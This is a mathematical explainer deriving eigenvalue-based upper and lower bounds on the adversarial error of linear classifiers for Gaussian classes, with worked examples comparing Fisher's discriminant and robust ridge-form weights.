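# Spectral bounds on the adversarial robustness of linear classifiers

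## Linear classifiers, covariance and bounded L2 perturbations

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes according to the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. An attacker who knows the weights can often find a small change to an input, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the classifier label it wrongly. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Spectral bounds are upper and lower bounds on how much accuracy the classifier loses when the attacker makes the worst possible change of a given size. They are called spectral because they use the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which describe how widely the inputs scatter in different directions.

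Interest in the robustness of linear classifiers comes partly from work on deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely visible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and named such images adversarial examples. Their experiments on handwritten digits included linear classifiers. An average change of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of one of them to zero on its own training images, and two networks with hidden layers needed about the same (0.058 and 0.065). Security researchers had already studied evasion of linear classifiers, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then argued that deep networks are fragile because they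 behave almost linearly around each input, so many tiny changes, one per coordinate, add up to a large change in the output. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead attributed the fragility to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists several other explanations. Whatever the right explanation for deep networks, one can work out the best attack on a linear model exactly, by hand.

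### The score and the distance to the boundary

An input is a vector x with d coordinates (a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784), and its true label y is either +1 or −1. The classifier has a weight vector θ and gives x a score equal to the inner product θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. The sign of the score is the predicted class. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a hyperplane perpendicular to θ (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three).

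Many classifiers also add a constant b to the score. The constant shifts the boundary without rotating it, and an attacker who can only change x cannot change b. Everything below therefore also holds for the score θᵀx + b, so the formulas omit b.

The score is not yet a distance. If we double θ, every score doubles while every prediction stays the same. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖, removes this arbitrariness, and multiplying by the label records whether the prediction is right:

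signed distance = yθᵀx / ‖θ‖

The signed distance from x to the boundary is positive for a correctly classified input and negative for a misclassified one, and its absolute value is the ordinary distance. If θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and x = (2, 1) with label +1, the score is 10 and the signed distance is 10/5 = 2. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the ordinary distance to measure robustness at a point, since it is the length of the shortest perturbation that brings x to the boundary.

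### The worst perturbation within a budget

Suppose the attacker may add any vector δ whose Euclidean length (also called its L2 length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates) is at most ε. This ε is the perturbation budget. The attacker wants to push yθᵀ(x + δ) as low as possible, below zero if the budget allows. Expanding the product gives

yθᵀ(x + δ) = yθᵀx + yθᵀδ

and only the last term is under the attacker's control. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it: the inner product of two vectors is never larger in absolute value than the product of their lengths, and it reaches that limit only when the vectors are parallel. Hence yθᵀδ ≥ −‖θ‖‖δ‖ ≥ −ε‖θ‖. The perturbation

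δ* = −εyθ / ‖θ‖

attains the limit, because y² = 1 and θᵀθ = ‖θ‖², and no other perturbation within the budget does. In the small example above, a budget of 1 moves (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). The score drops from 10 to 5 and the signed distance from 2 to 1.

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, give the same formula for an attacker who maximises the loss of a logistic regression model. The two attackers choose the same perturbation because the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)), always falls as yθᵀx rises.

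Neither x nor the covariance of the data appears in δ*. The attacker moves every input of class +1 by the same vector and every input of class −1 by its opposite, which reduces each signed distance by exactly ε. The covariance affects only how many inputs cross the boundary as a result. In a deep network, the best direction varies from input to input, so attackers need a numerical search such as projected gradient descent.

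A random perturbation of the same length changes the score far less. In d dimensions, a random unit vector has an inner product of only about 1/√d with any fixed unit vector, so most of a random perturbation is parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the score. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier tolerates random noise longer than the worst perturbation by a factor that grows like √d. They also trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between the classes, to distinguish fours from fives in digit images scaled to length 1. It misclassified 7.0% of test images. The shortest label-flipping perturbation they could find had an average length of 0.08, whereas random noise could reach length 0.97 before more than 1% of random draws flipped the label. For comparison, the nearest image of the other digit was on average 0.72 away.

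These results depend on measuring perturbations by L2 length. If the attacker may instead change each coordinate by up to ε, the best perturbation is −εy sign(θ), and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this attack to a logistic regression model that separates threes from sevens. With ε = 0.25 per pixel, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of 0.25 in all 784 pixels has an L2 length of 7, so this result is not directly comparable to one with an L2 budget of 0.25.

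### Where the extra errors come from

The natural error P_e is the probability that the classifier gets an unperturbed input wrong. The adversarial error P'_e is the probability that it gets the input wrong after the worst perturbation within the budget. Since the worst perturbation lowers every signed distance by ε, both are probabilities about the same quantity (counting an input that lies exactly on the boundary as an error):

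P_e = P(yθᵀx/‖θ‖ ≤ 0)

P'_e = P(yθᵀx/‖θ‖ ≤ ε)

Subtracting gives the identity on which the rest of the theory builds:

P'_e − P_e = P(0 < yθᵀx/‖θ‖ ≤ ε)

The attack therefore raises the error by exactly the probability that an input is correctly classified and lies within ε of the boundary. Inputs that were already misclassified stay misclassified, and the attack cannot push a correctly classified input across the boundary if it lies farther than ε away. This identity does not assume Gaussian data or any particular method of choosing θ.

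*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the adversarial error of any score function, linear or not, into the natural error plus a "boundary error", the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within the perturbation radius of the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat and the region within that radius is a slab of constant thickness, so an input's signed distance from the boundary determines whether it lies in the region.

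Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use the condition under which a perturbation can flip the classifier's output, which for L2 perturbations is ε‖θ‖ ≥ |θᵀx|. Inputs on both sides of the boundary can satisfy it, including misclassified inputs, which a flip would correct. The probability that a flip is possible is therefore at least as large as the rise in error, and usually somewhat larger.

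A toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues illustrates the identity and shows how little natural error indicates about robustness. Each image is a square grid of d pixels containing one bright line, vertical in class +1 and horizontal in class −1. Every pixel also has a faint brightness offset, +a in class +1 and −a in class −1. A linear classifier can ignore the line's orientation and make no natural errors by summing the brightness of the pixels. But every image lies at the same distance, √d·a, from this classifier's boundary, so the adversarial error is 0% for any budget below that distance and 100% for any budget at or above it. With d = 2,500 and a = 0.002, the critical budget is 0.1, and the attack changes each pixel by only 0.002 in images with an L2 norm of about 7. No linear classifier that is perfectly accurate on this task has a larger average distance to the boundary, so better training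 would not help.

The rise in error depends on how the signed distances are distributed, in particular on how many fall between 0 and ε. Their spread depends on how much the inputs vary in the direction of θ.

### Covariance, eigenvalues and the Rayleigh quotient

Take the inputs of one class and let μ be their mean. Their covariance matrix is

Σ = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ]

where E stands for the average over the class. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j, which is positive if they tend to rise together. The simplest theory assumes that both classes have the same Σ and differ only in their means.

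An eigenvector of Σ is a nonzero vector v that Σ only scales, so that Σv = λv for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. Because Σ is symmetric, it has d eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that eigenvector, so it is never negative.

In two dimensions, the inputs of a class form a cloud that is roughly an ellipse if the data are Gaussian. Its long and short axes point along the two eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the square roots of the eigenvalues are the standard deviations along those axes. Picot and colleagues use an example with variance 0.0212 along the horizontal coordinate, variance 0.0042 along the vertical one and covariance 0.0036. The eigenvalues are about 0.0219 and 0.0035, so the standard deviation is 0.148 along the long axis and 0.059 along the short one. The long axis tilts about 11 degrees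 up from the horizontal. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, here about 6.3, is the eigenvalue spread, which numerical analysts call the condition number. It equals 1 when the cloud is round and becomes infinite if the cloud is completely flat in some direction.

A weight vector rarely points exactly along one of these axes. For a general θ, the variance of the score within a class is

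E[(θᵀ(x − μ))²] = θᵀΣθ

and dividing by θᵀθ = ‖θ‖² gives the variance of the signed distance. This ratio, θᵀΣθ / θᵀθ, is the Rayleigh quotient of θ. It is the variance of the data along the direction of θ, and rescaling θ does not change it.

The Rayleigh quotient always lies between the smallest eigenvalue λ_min and the largest eigenvalue λ_max. To prove it, write θ as a combination of the unit eigenvectors, θ = c₁v₁ + … + c_d v_d. Since these are at right angles, all the cross terms vanish, and

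θᵀΣθ / θᵀθ = (λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d²) / (c₁² + … + c_d²)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues with nonnegative weights, so it lies between the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, and the largest, λ_max. It equals either of these when θ is an eigenvector for that eigenvalue.

In the two-dimensional example, a horizontal θ has a Rayleigh quotient of 0.0212, close to the maximum. Turning θ up by 45 degrees gives 0.0163, turning it down by 45 degrees gives 0.0091, and a vertical θ gives 0.0042. So the amount of variation along θ can differ quite a lot between two classifiers on the same data, and the eigenvalues only bound it.

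The square root of the Rayleigh quotient is the standard deviation of the data along θ, so it is the natural unit for the attacker's budget ε. Dividing ε by it gives the standardised shift s. For the horizontal θ above, a budget of ε = 0.1 gives s ≈ 0.69.

### The normal distribution function

We need a distribution over inputs to calculate how a shift changes the error, and the standard choice is Gaussian. If the inputs of a class are jointly Gaussian, every weighted sum of their coordinates is also Gaussian. The signed distance is therefore Gaussian for any d, with variance equal to the Rayleigh quotient.

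The function Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is at most t. For instance, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159 and Φ(−2) ≈ 0.023. Because Φ is strictly increasing from 0 to 1, it has an inverse, Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so, for example, Φ⁻¹(0.10) ≈ −1.28. The two-sided eigenvalue bound will use Φ⁻¹ to convert the natural error rate in this way.

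The curve is far from straight, so the effect of an attack depends heavily on the starting point. Moving one standard deviation to the right from −2 raises the probability from 2.3% to 15.9%. The same move from −4 raises it from 0.003% to 0.13%. The second rise is about a hundred times smaller in percentage points, but larger relative to the starting error.

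## Proof for Gaussian classes: the two-sided eigenvalue bound

Suppose the two labels are equally likely and the inputs of each class are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. For this model, Picot and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the adversarial error that depend only on the natural error, the budget, and the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. They derive the exact adversarial error and then use the eigenvalues to bound one quantity in it.

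### The exact adversarial error

Multiplying an input by its label reflects class −1 onto class +1, so yx has the distribution N(μ, Σ) in both classes. The signed distance yθᵀx/‖θ‖ is therefore Gaussian, with the Rayleigh quotient as its variance. Its mean is m = θᵀμ/‖θ‖, the signed distance from the class mean to the boundary. Writing r for the square root of the Rayleigh quotient, the natural error is

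P_e = P(signed distance ≤ 0) = Φ(−m/r) = Φ(−θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

The worst perturbation lowers every signed distance by ε, which gives

P'_e = P(signed distance ≤ ε) = Φ((ε − m)/r) = Φ((ε‖θ‖ − θᵀμ) / √(θᵀΣθ))

This formula is standard. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves it again as a lemma and credits variants to earlier work.

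The mean μ enters both expressions only through m/r, and the natural error determines m/r. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the first expression gives Φ⁻¹(P_e) = −m/r. Substituting this into the second gives

P'_e = Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(P_e)), where s = ε/r = ε‖θ‖ / √(θᵀΣθ)

So the attack moves the classifier s standard deviations to the right along the normal curve from the point set by its natural error. Two classifiers with the same natural error differ in adversarial error only if their standardised shifts differ, that is, if the data vary more along one weight vector than the other.

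### From the exact error to the eigenvalues

Computing s requires θ and the whole matrix Σ. The Rayleigh quotient always lies between λ_min and λ_max, however, so r lies between √λ_min and √λ_max, and

ε/√λ_max ≤ s ≤ ε/√λ_min

Because Φ is increasing, adding Φ⁻¹(P_e) to each part and applying Φ preserves the order:

Φ(ε/√λ_max + Φ⁻¹(P_e)) ≤ P'_e ≤ Φ(ε/√λ_min + Φ⁻¹(P_e))

This is Picot and colleagues' Proposition 2. The lower bound is exact when θ is an eigenvector for λ_max, and the upper bound when θ is an eigenvector for λ_min. For any other θ, both inequalities are strict. If Σ = σ²I, the data vary equally in all directions and every θ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ². The two bounds then coincide, and P'_e = Φ(ε/σ + Φ⁻¹(P_e)) for every linear classifier.

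The two standardised shifts in the bounds differ by a factor equal to the square root of the eigenvalue spread. For a natural error of 5% and standard deviations between 0.5 and 2 along the axes, the eigenvalue spread is 16. With a budget of ε = 1, the bounds are 12.6% and 63.9%, a wide interval. With ε = 0.1, they are 5.5% and 7.4%. The interval narrows as ε shrinks because both bounds approach P_e.

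Both bounds depend on the classifier only through P_e and increase with it. By either bound, the more accurate of two classifiers is always the more robust, and two classifiers with equal natural error are equally robust. The inequalities contain no trade-off, although Picot and colleagues title the proposition "Accuracy-robustness trade-offs". A trade-off can arise only because changing θ to reduce the natural error may also change r.

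If the attacker can instead change each coordinate by up to ε, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖θ‖ in the exact formula. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) derives this version. The sum is between ‖θ‖ and √d‖θ‖, so the lower bound still holds, but the shift in the upper bound grows by a factor of √d, which is 28 for digit images with 784 pixels.

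### The largest possible rise in error

One can also ask how much damage an attack can do whatever the natural error is. Let t = Φ⁻¹(P_e). The rise in error is

P'_e − P_e = Φ(t + s) − Φ(t)

which is the area under the normal density between t and t + s. The area is largest when this interval of fixed width sits symmetrically around the peak of the density, at t = −s/2. (The derivative with respect to t is the density at t + s minus the density at t. It is positive to the left of −s/2 and negative to the right.) Hence

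P'_e − P_e ≤ Φ(s/2) − Φ(−s/2) = 2Φ(s/2) − 1

The worst case is a classifier whose class means lie ε/2 from the boundary on the correct side, so that the attack moves them to ε/2 on the wrong side. Since 2Φ(s/2) − 1 grows with s and s is at most ε/√λ_min, every linear classifier on these data satisfies

P'_e − P_e ≤ 2Φ(ε/(2√λ_min)) − 1

This ceiling depends on neither θ nor the natural error. For small shifts it is close to s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, so halving a small budget roughly halves the ceiling. The quantity 2Φ(s/2) − 1 is the total variation distance between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means s apart, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) includes the approximation s/√(2π) among its "well-known" bounds.

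A classifier with a very low natural error can stay far below the ceiling. At s = 1 the ceiling is 38.3 percentage points, and a classifier with a natural error of 30.9% reaches it. When the natural error is 0.1%, the error under attack is only 1.8%.

The ceiling becomes useless when the data hardly vary in some direction, because it goes to 1 as λ_min goes to 0, and no probability can rise by more than 1 anyway. With ε = 0.1, the ceiling is 38 percentage points if the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, 68 points if it is 0.05 and 95 points if it is 0.025. At 0.01, the ceiling is within a ten-thousandth of a point of 100. The upper bound on P'_e also goes to 1 as λ_min goes to 0, for any natural error above zero.

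The upper bound can be 1 whether an attack is disastrous or harmless. In the bright-line images of Fawzi and colleagues, the score of the brightness-summing classifier does not vary within a class, and the adversarial error jumps from 0% to 100% at the critical budget. But if one pixel is black in every image, its variance is zero, so λ_min = 0 and the upper bound is 1 even for a classifier that gives the pixel no weight and has a small standardised shift. The smallest eigenvalue is informative about a classifier only if the classifier's weight vector points near the corresponding eigenvector. The lower bound does not involve λ_min, so it is unaffected in both cases.

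### The two-dimensional example

Picot and colleagues illustrate the model with ε = 0.1, μ = (−0.0218, 0.0425) and the covariance matrix Σ from the earlier two-dimensional example. They drew the coordinates of μ and the entries of a matrix A from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05 and set Σ = AAᵀ, rather than fitting μ and Σ to data.

Σ has eigenvalues 0.0219 and 0.0035, so the standardised shift lies between 0.1/0.148 = 0.675 and 0.1/0.0589 = 1.698 for every linear classifier. The rise is therefore at most 60.4 percentage points.

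The natural and adversarial errors depend only on the direction of θ, so in two dimensions a single angle describes each classifier without an offset. Picot and colleagues computed both accuracies for all angles. Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹μ, has the lowest natural error and lies at 1.814 radians (104 degrees). Its accuracy is 78.4% on unperturbed inputs and 18.3% under attack. The classifier with the lowest adversarial error lies at 2.783 radians (159 degrees), with an accuracy of 60.8% on unperturbed inputs and 30.9% under attack.

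The table compares these two classifiers with the bounds. It also includes the classifiers whose weight vectors point along the long and short axes of the data, for which one of the bounds is exact.

| Weight vector | Standard deviation along θ | Standardised shift s | Natural error | Lower bound | Adversarial error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short axis | 0.059 | 1.70 | 21.7% | 45.8% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
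| Fisher's discriminant | 0.059 | 1.69 | 21.6% | 45.6% | 81.7% | 81.9% |
| Least adversarial error | 0.129 | 0.77 | 39.2% | 65.6% | 69.1% | 92.3% |
| Long axis | 0.148 | 0.68 | 46.5% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 94.6% |

For Fisher's discriminant, the upper bound is nearly exact and the lower bound is 36 points too low, because the discriminant's direction is within about 3 degrees of the short axis. It points this way because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ stretches μ most where the variance is smallest. The classifier with the least adversarial error lies 32 degrees from the long axis, where the lower bound is within 4 points of the true value and the upper bound is 23 points too high.

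The bounds rank these two classifiers in the wrong order. Both bounds are lower for Fisher's discriminant because its natural error is lower, but its adversarial error is 12.6 points higher because its standardised shift is more than twice as large. Only the exact formula takes that difference into account.

Fisher's discriminant is also close to the worst case for the rise in error, with a rise of 60.1 points against a ceiling of 60.4. Its class means lie 0.0465 from the boundary, almost exactly half the budget.

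### A budget larger than the class mean

The length of μ in this example is 0.048, and the attack budget is about twice that. The class means lie at most ‖μ‖ from any boundary through the origin, so the attack pushes both of them onto the wrong side, whatever the direction of θ. More than half of the attacked inputs are then misclassified. A classifier that labels every input +1 is wrong 50% of the time with or without an attack. Under attack, this is a lower error rate than that of Fisher's discriminant (81.7%) or the best linear classifier through the origin (69.1%).

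*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates a theorem that gives the least adversarial error of any classifier, linear or not, for two equally likely Gaussian classes. When the budget is at least ‖μ‖, this error is 1/2, so no classifier does better than guessing. This is because the attacker can subtract μ from every input of class +1 and add μ to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the distribution N(0, Σ), and the attacked input carries no information about its label. Kumano excludes this case by assuming a budget smaller than ‖μ‖.

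It also explains why Picot and colleagues' comparison of training methods omits ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the loss on attacked inputs. In this example, that method returns θ = 0, a model that gives both labels probability 1/2 for every input. Their random draw of μ was typical in this respect, since about 86% of draws have a length below 0.1 if both coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.05.

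The large budget also changes which directions are "robust". The adversarial error is Φ((ε − m)/r), and here ε − m is positive for every θ, so a larger r lowers the error towards 50%. The defender therefore gains by choosing a direction in which the data are widely scattered, because more inputs happen to remain on the correct side. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness in the example comes from this effect.

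The conflict nearly disappears when the budget is slightly below ‖μ‖. Kumano shows that for any budget smaller than ‖μ‖, the weight vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ minimizes adversarial error, where τ ≥ 0 solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε. This is Fisher's discriminant with τ added to every eigenvalue before inversion. For the same μ and Σ and a budget of 0.04, this classifier has a natural error of 22.5% and an adversarial error of 45.3%, compared with 21.6% and 45.6% for Fisher's discriminant. Halving the budget again, to 0.02, brings the two adversarial errors within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, at 32.7%. The eigenvalue bounds for Fisher's discriminant are then 25.8% and 32.8%, so the upper bound is still the informative one.

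### Offsets and unequal classes

The derivation so far has assumed equally likely labels, means at μ and −μ, and a boundary through the origin. In practice, classifiers usually have an offset b, and classes are rarely of equal size. Class means μ₊ and μ₋ that are not symmetric about the origin add no further difficulty, because one can set μ = (μ₊ − μ₋)/2 and absorb their midpoint into the offset.

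With an offset, the two classes have different natural errors:

P₊ = Φ(−(θᵀμ + b) / √(θᵀΣθ)) and P₋ = Φ(−(θᵀμ − b) / √(θᵀΣθ))

A positive b moves the boundary away from the mean of class +1 and towards the mean of class −1. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) treats balanced classes with round covariance in this way, computing a rate for each class before adding them up. The attack still lowers every signed distance by ε, so it adds the same s to both arguments. If a fraction π₊ of inputs belongs to class +1 and a fraction π₋ to class −1, the overall adversarial error is

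P'_e = π₊Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(P₊)) + π₋Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(P₋))

which is the formula of Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues with the Euclidean length of θ in place of the sum of absolute weights. The eigenvalue bound therefore holds for each class separately, with P₊ or P₋ in place of P_e. If the classes have different covariance matrices, each class needs its own eigenvalues.

Applying the bound directly to the overall error can make the lower bound false, but not the upper bound. Suppose Σ = σ²I, s = 1, and the classes are equally likely, with natural errors of 2% and 30%. The attack raises these to 14.6% and 68.3%, so the overall error goes from 16% to 41.4%. Inserting the overall 16% into the symmetric formula gives 50.2%. Because Σ = σ²I, this is both the lower and the upper bound, but the actual error of 41.4% is below it, so the lower bound fails.

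The upper bound still holds because the curve that takes a natural error p to Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(p)) is concave. Its slope is exp(−st − s²/2) with t = Φ⁻¹(p), which falls as p rises. The average of two points on a concave curve never lies above the curve, so the true overall error is at most Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(P_e)), and hence at most the upper eigenvalue bound. The limit on the rise in error also still holds, because it applies to each class and therefore to their average. The constant guess is the extreme case for the lower bound. It gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, and no attack changes either. With s = 1, the symmetric formula would put its adversarial error at 84% instead of 50%.

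Unequal classes also affect which classifier is best under attack. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, prove that for two balanced classes with round covariance, the classifier with the least natural error also has the least adversarial error. If the classes are unequal, no classifier minimises both. The two optimal boundaries are parallel but lie at different distances from the midpoint between the means:

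σ² ln(π₊/π₋) / (2‖μ‖) without an attack, and σ² ln(π₊/π₋) / (2(‖μ‖ − ε)) with one

An attack reduces the effective separation of the classes, so the prior odds of the labels should have more influence on the boundary. With σ = 1, ‖μ‖ = 2, ε = 1 and 90% of inputs in class +1, the best boundary moves from 0.55 to 1.10 from the midpoint between the class means, on the side of the rarer class. The bound applies to either boundary if one evaluates it separately for each class.

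### Class covariance and pooled covariance

The matrix Σ in the bound is the covariance within one class. A standard covariance routine that receives all the inputs without their labels returns something else, the covariance of the pooled data, which also contains the separation between the classes. For equally likely classes with means μ and −μ, the pooled mean is zero and the pooled covariance is

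S = Σ + μμᵀ

When the two classes are equally likely, the pooled covariance is S = Σ + μμᵀ. (With unequal classes, the second term is 4π₊π₋μμᵀ.) Along any unit vector v, the pooled variance is vᵀΣv + (vᵀμ)², which is at least the class variance vᵀΣv. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of S are therefore at least as large as those of Σ, and generally larger.

Using S in place of Σ makes both standardised shifts in the bounds smaller, which lowers both bounds. The lower bound remains valid but is looser, and the upper bound can fall below the true adversarial error.

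A one-dimensional example shows this. Let the class means be 2 and −2, the variance within each class 1, and the budget 1. The natural error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%, and the adversarial error is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. With a single eigenvalue the two bounds coincide, and computing them from the class variance gives the adversarial error exactly. The pooled variance is 1 + 2² = 5, so using it instead shrinks the shift from 1 to 1/√5 = 0.447 and makes both bounds Φ(0.447 − 2), or 6.0%. This is a correct but loose lower bound, but as an upper bound it is too low by almost 10 percentage points. The mistake grows as the classes move apart, because the pooled standard deviation is √(1 + ‖μ‖²/σ²) times the class standard deviation.

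The same error would invalidate the upper bound in Picot and colleagues' example. The eigenvalues are 0.0219 and 0.0035 within a class, but 0.0221 and 0.0056 when pooled. For Fisher's discriminant, using the pooled values would change the lower bound from 45.6% to 45.5% and the upper bound from 81.9% to 71.1%, which is below the true adversarial error of 81.7%.

The mistake does not show up in training, because S⁻¹μ is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹μ, so Fisher's discriminant computed from the pooled covariance is exactly the same classifier. One can correct it by subtracting the mean of each class from its own inputs before computing the covariance, or by subtracting μμᵀ afterwards. Dan and colleagues subtract afterwards when they estimate Σ from a sample. They average xxᵀ over all inputs, estimate μ by the average μ̂ of yx, and subtract μ̂μ̂ᵀ.

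## Analysis of trained weights: what eigenvalue spread implies

The standardised shifts in the two eigenvalue bounds differ by a factor of √κ, where κ is the eigenvalue spread. If κ = 100, one classifier can have ten times the shift of another on the same data. A wide spread therefore allows large differences in robustness, but a given classifier's position within that range depends on the direction of its weight vector. Training determines that direction, so we need to know which directions training tends to produce.

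### The direction of Fisher's discriminant

Choose coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, and let μ_i be the component of the class mean along the i-th one. Fisher's discriminant, Σ⁻¹μ, then gives direction i the weight μ_i/λ_i. It has the lowest natural error of all weight vectors because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to Σ^(1/2)θ and Σ^(−1/2)μ,

θᵀμ ≤ √(θᵀΣθ) · √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

with equality only if θ is a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. The least natural error is therefore Φ(−√(μ₁²/λ₁ + … + μ_d²/λ_d)). Each direction contributes its class signal μ_i measured in standard deviations, so a tiny difference between the class means is worth as much as a large one if the data are correspondingly narrow. The attacker's budget, on the other hand, is an absolute length.

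The Rayleigh quotient of Fisher's discriminant is

μᵀΣ⁻¹μ / μᵀΣ⁻²μ = (μ₁²/λ₁ + … + μ_d²/λ_d) / (μ₁²/λ₁² + … + μ_d²/λ_d²)

The Rayleigh quotient of Fisher's discriminant is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, in which λ_i has weight μ_i²/λ_i². Dividing an eigenvalue by 10 multiplies its weight by 100, so very little class signal in a low-variance direction can greatly lower the quotient. For example, with eigenvalues fixed at 1 and 0.01, a spread of 100, the quotient still depends heavily on the class mean (1, m). If m = 0, the discriminant does not use the second direction and the quotient is 1, the largest possible. It falls to 0.505 at m = 0.01 and to 0.0125, close to the smallest possible, at m = 0.2.

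### The weights that minimise adversarial error

Kumano's formula for the most robust weights, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, follows from a short calculation. Assume ε < ‖μ‖. Minimising the adversarial error means maximising

(θᵀμ − ε‖θ‖) / √(θᵀΣθ)

which is positive for θ = μ and therefore positive at its maximum. Setting the gradient to zero gives

μ − εθ/‖θ‖ = kΣθ, with k = (θᵀμ − ε‖θ‖) / θᵀΣθ > 0

Rescaling θ does not change the classifier, so we may choose the scale at which k = 1. Writing τ = ε/‖θ‖, we get (Σ + τI)θ = μ, and hence

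θ = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = ε

The left side of the second equation is the length of the vector with components μ_i·τ/(λ_i + τ). Each factor τ/(λ_i + τ) rises from 0 to 1 as τ goes from 0 to infinity, so the length rises from 0 to ‖μ‖. Each budget below ‖μ‖ therefore corresponds to exactly one τ, and τ grows with the budget.

Statisticians call this the ridge form, after ridge regression, which also adds a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. The weight of direction i becomes μ_i/(λ_i + τ), which is Fisher's weight multiplied by λ_i/(λ_i + τ). Directions with variance far above τ keep almost all of their weight, and those with variance far below τ lose almost all of it. As ε approaches ‖μ‖, τ goes to infinity and the weight vector turns towards μ, which points along the line between the class means. The limit is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input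 to the class whose mean is closer.

The same formula describes Fisher's discriminant for noisier data. If we add independent Gaussian noise of variance τ to every coordinate, the class covariance becomes Σ + τI. The most accurate classifier on the noisy data is then the most robust one for the matching budget on the clean data.

### A worked example

Let Σ = diag(1, 0.01), μ = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.18. The class means differ by 2 in the first coordinate, which has standard deviation 1. They differ by only 0.4 in the second, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so the means are 4 standard deviations apart there, compared with 2 in the first. The shifts in the two bounds are 0.18 and 1.8.

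| Weight vector | Standard deviation along θ | Standardised shift s | Natural error | Lower bound | Adversarial error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 20), Fisher's discriminant | 0.112 | 1.61 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 26.6% | 33.1% |
| (1, 8) | 0.159 | 1.13 | 2.1% | 3.2% | 18.5% | 40.9% |
| (1, 3) | 0.330 | 0.55 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 16.2% | 60.5% |
| (1, 0.2), mean direction | 0.981 | 0.18 | 14.9% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 77.6% |

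Solving for τ at this budget gives τ ≈ 0.059 and weights (1, 3.06), so the third row is effectively the robust optimum. Its adversarial error is 10 points lower than that of Fisher's discriminant, but its natural error is 5 points higher. The weights (1, 8), which are optimal for a budget of about 0.12, achieve 8 of those 10 points while raising natural error by less than one point.

Turning the weights further towards the mean direction eventually increases error under attack too. The mean direction has the smallest rise in error of the four classifiers, less than 5 points, but its error is already 14.9% without an attack because it gives almost no weight to the more informative coordinate. Minimising the standardised shift therefore does not necessarily minimise error under attack.

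### When a wide spread is harmless

Narrowing the second coordinate further can lower or raise the adversarial error, depending on the budget. Reducing λ₂ from 0.01 to 0.0001, with everything else fixed, increases the eigenvalue spread from 100 to 10,000 and lowers the adversarial error of Fisher's discriminant from 26.6% to 2.0%. With a slightly larger budget of 0.22, the same change raises the error from 39.5% to 97.4%.

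The two cases differ because 0.18 is below the class signal of 0.2 in the second coordinate and 0.22 is above it. As the variance in one direction goes to zero, Fisher's discriminant comes to rely on that direction alone, and the inputs of each class approach distance |μ_i| from the boundary. In the limit, the adversarial error jumps from 0% to 100% at a budget of |μ_i|, as in the bright-line images. A low-variance direction is dangerous when its class signal is large compared with the standard deviation and small compared with the budget.

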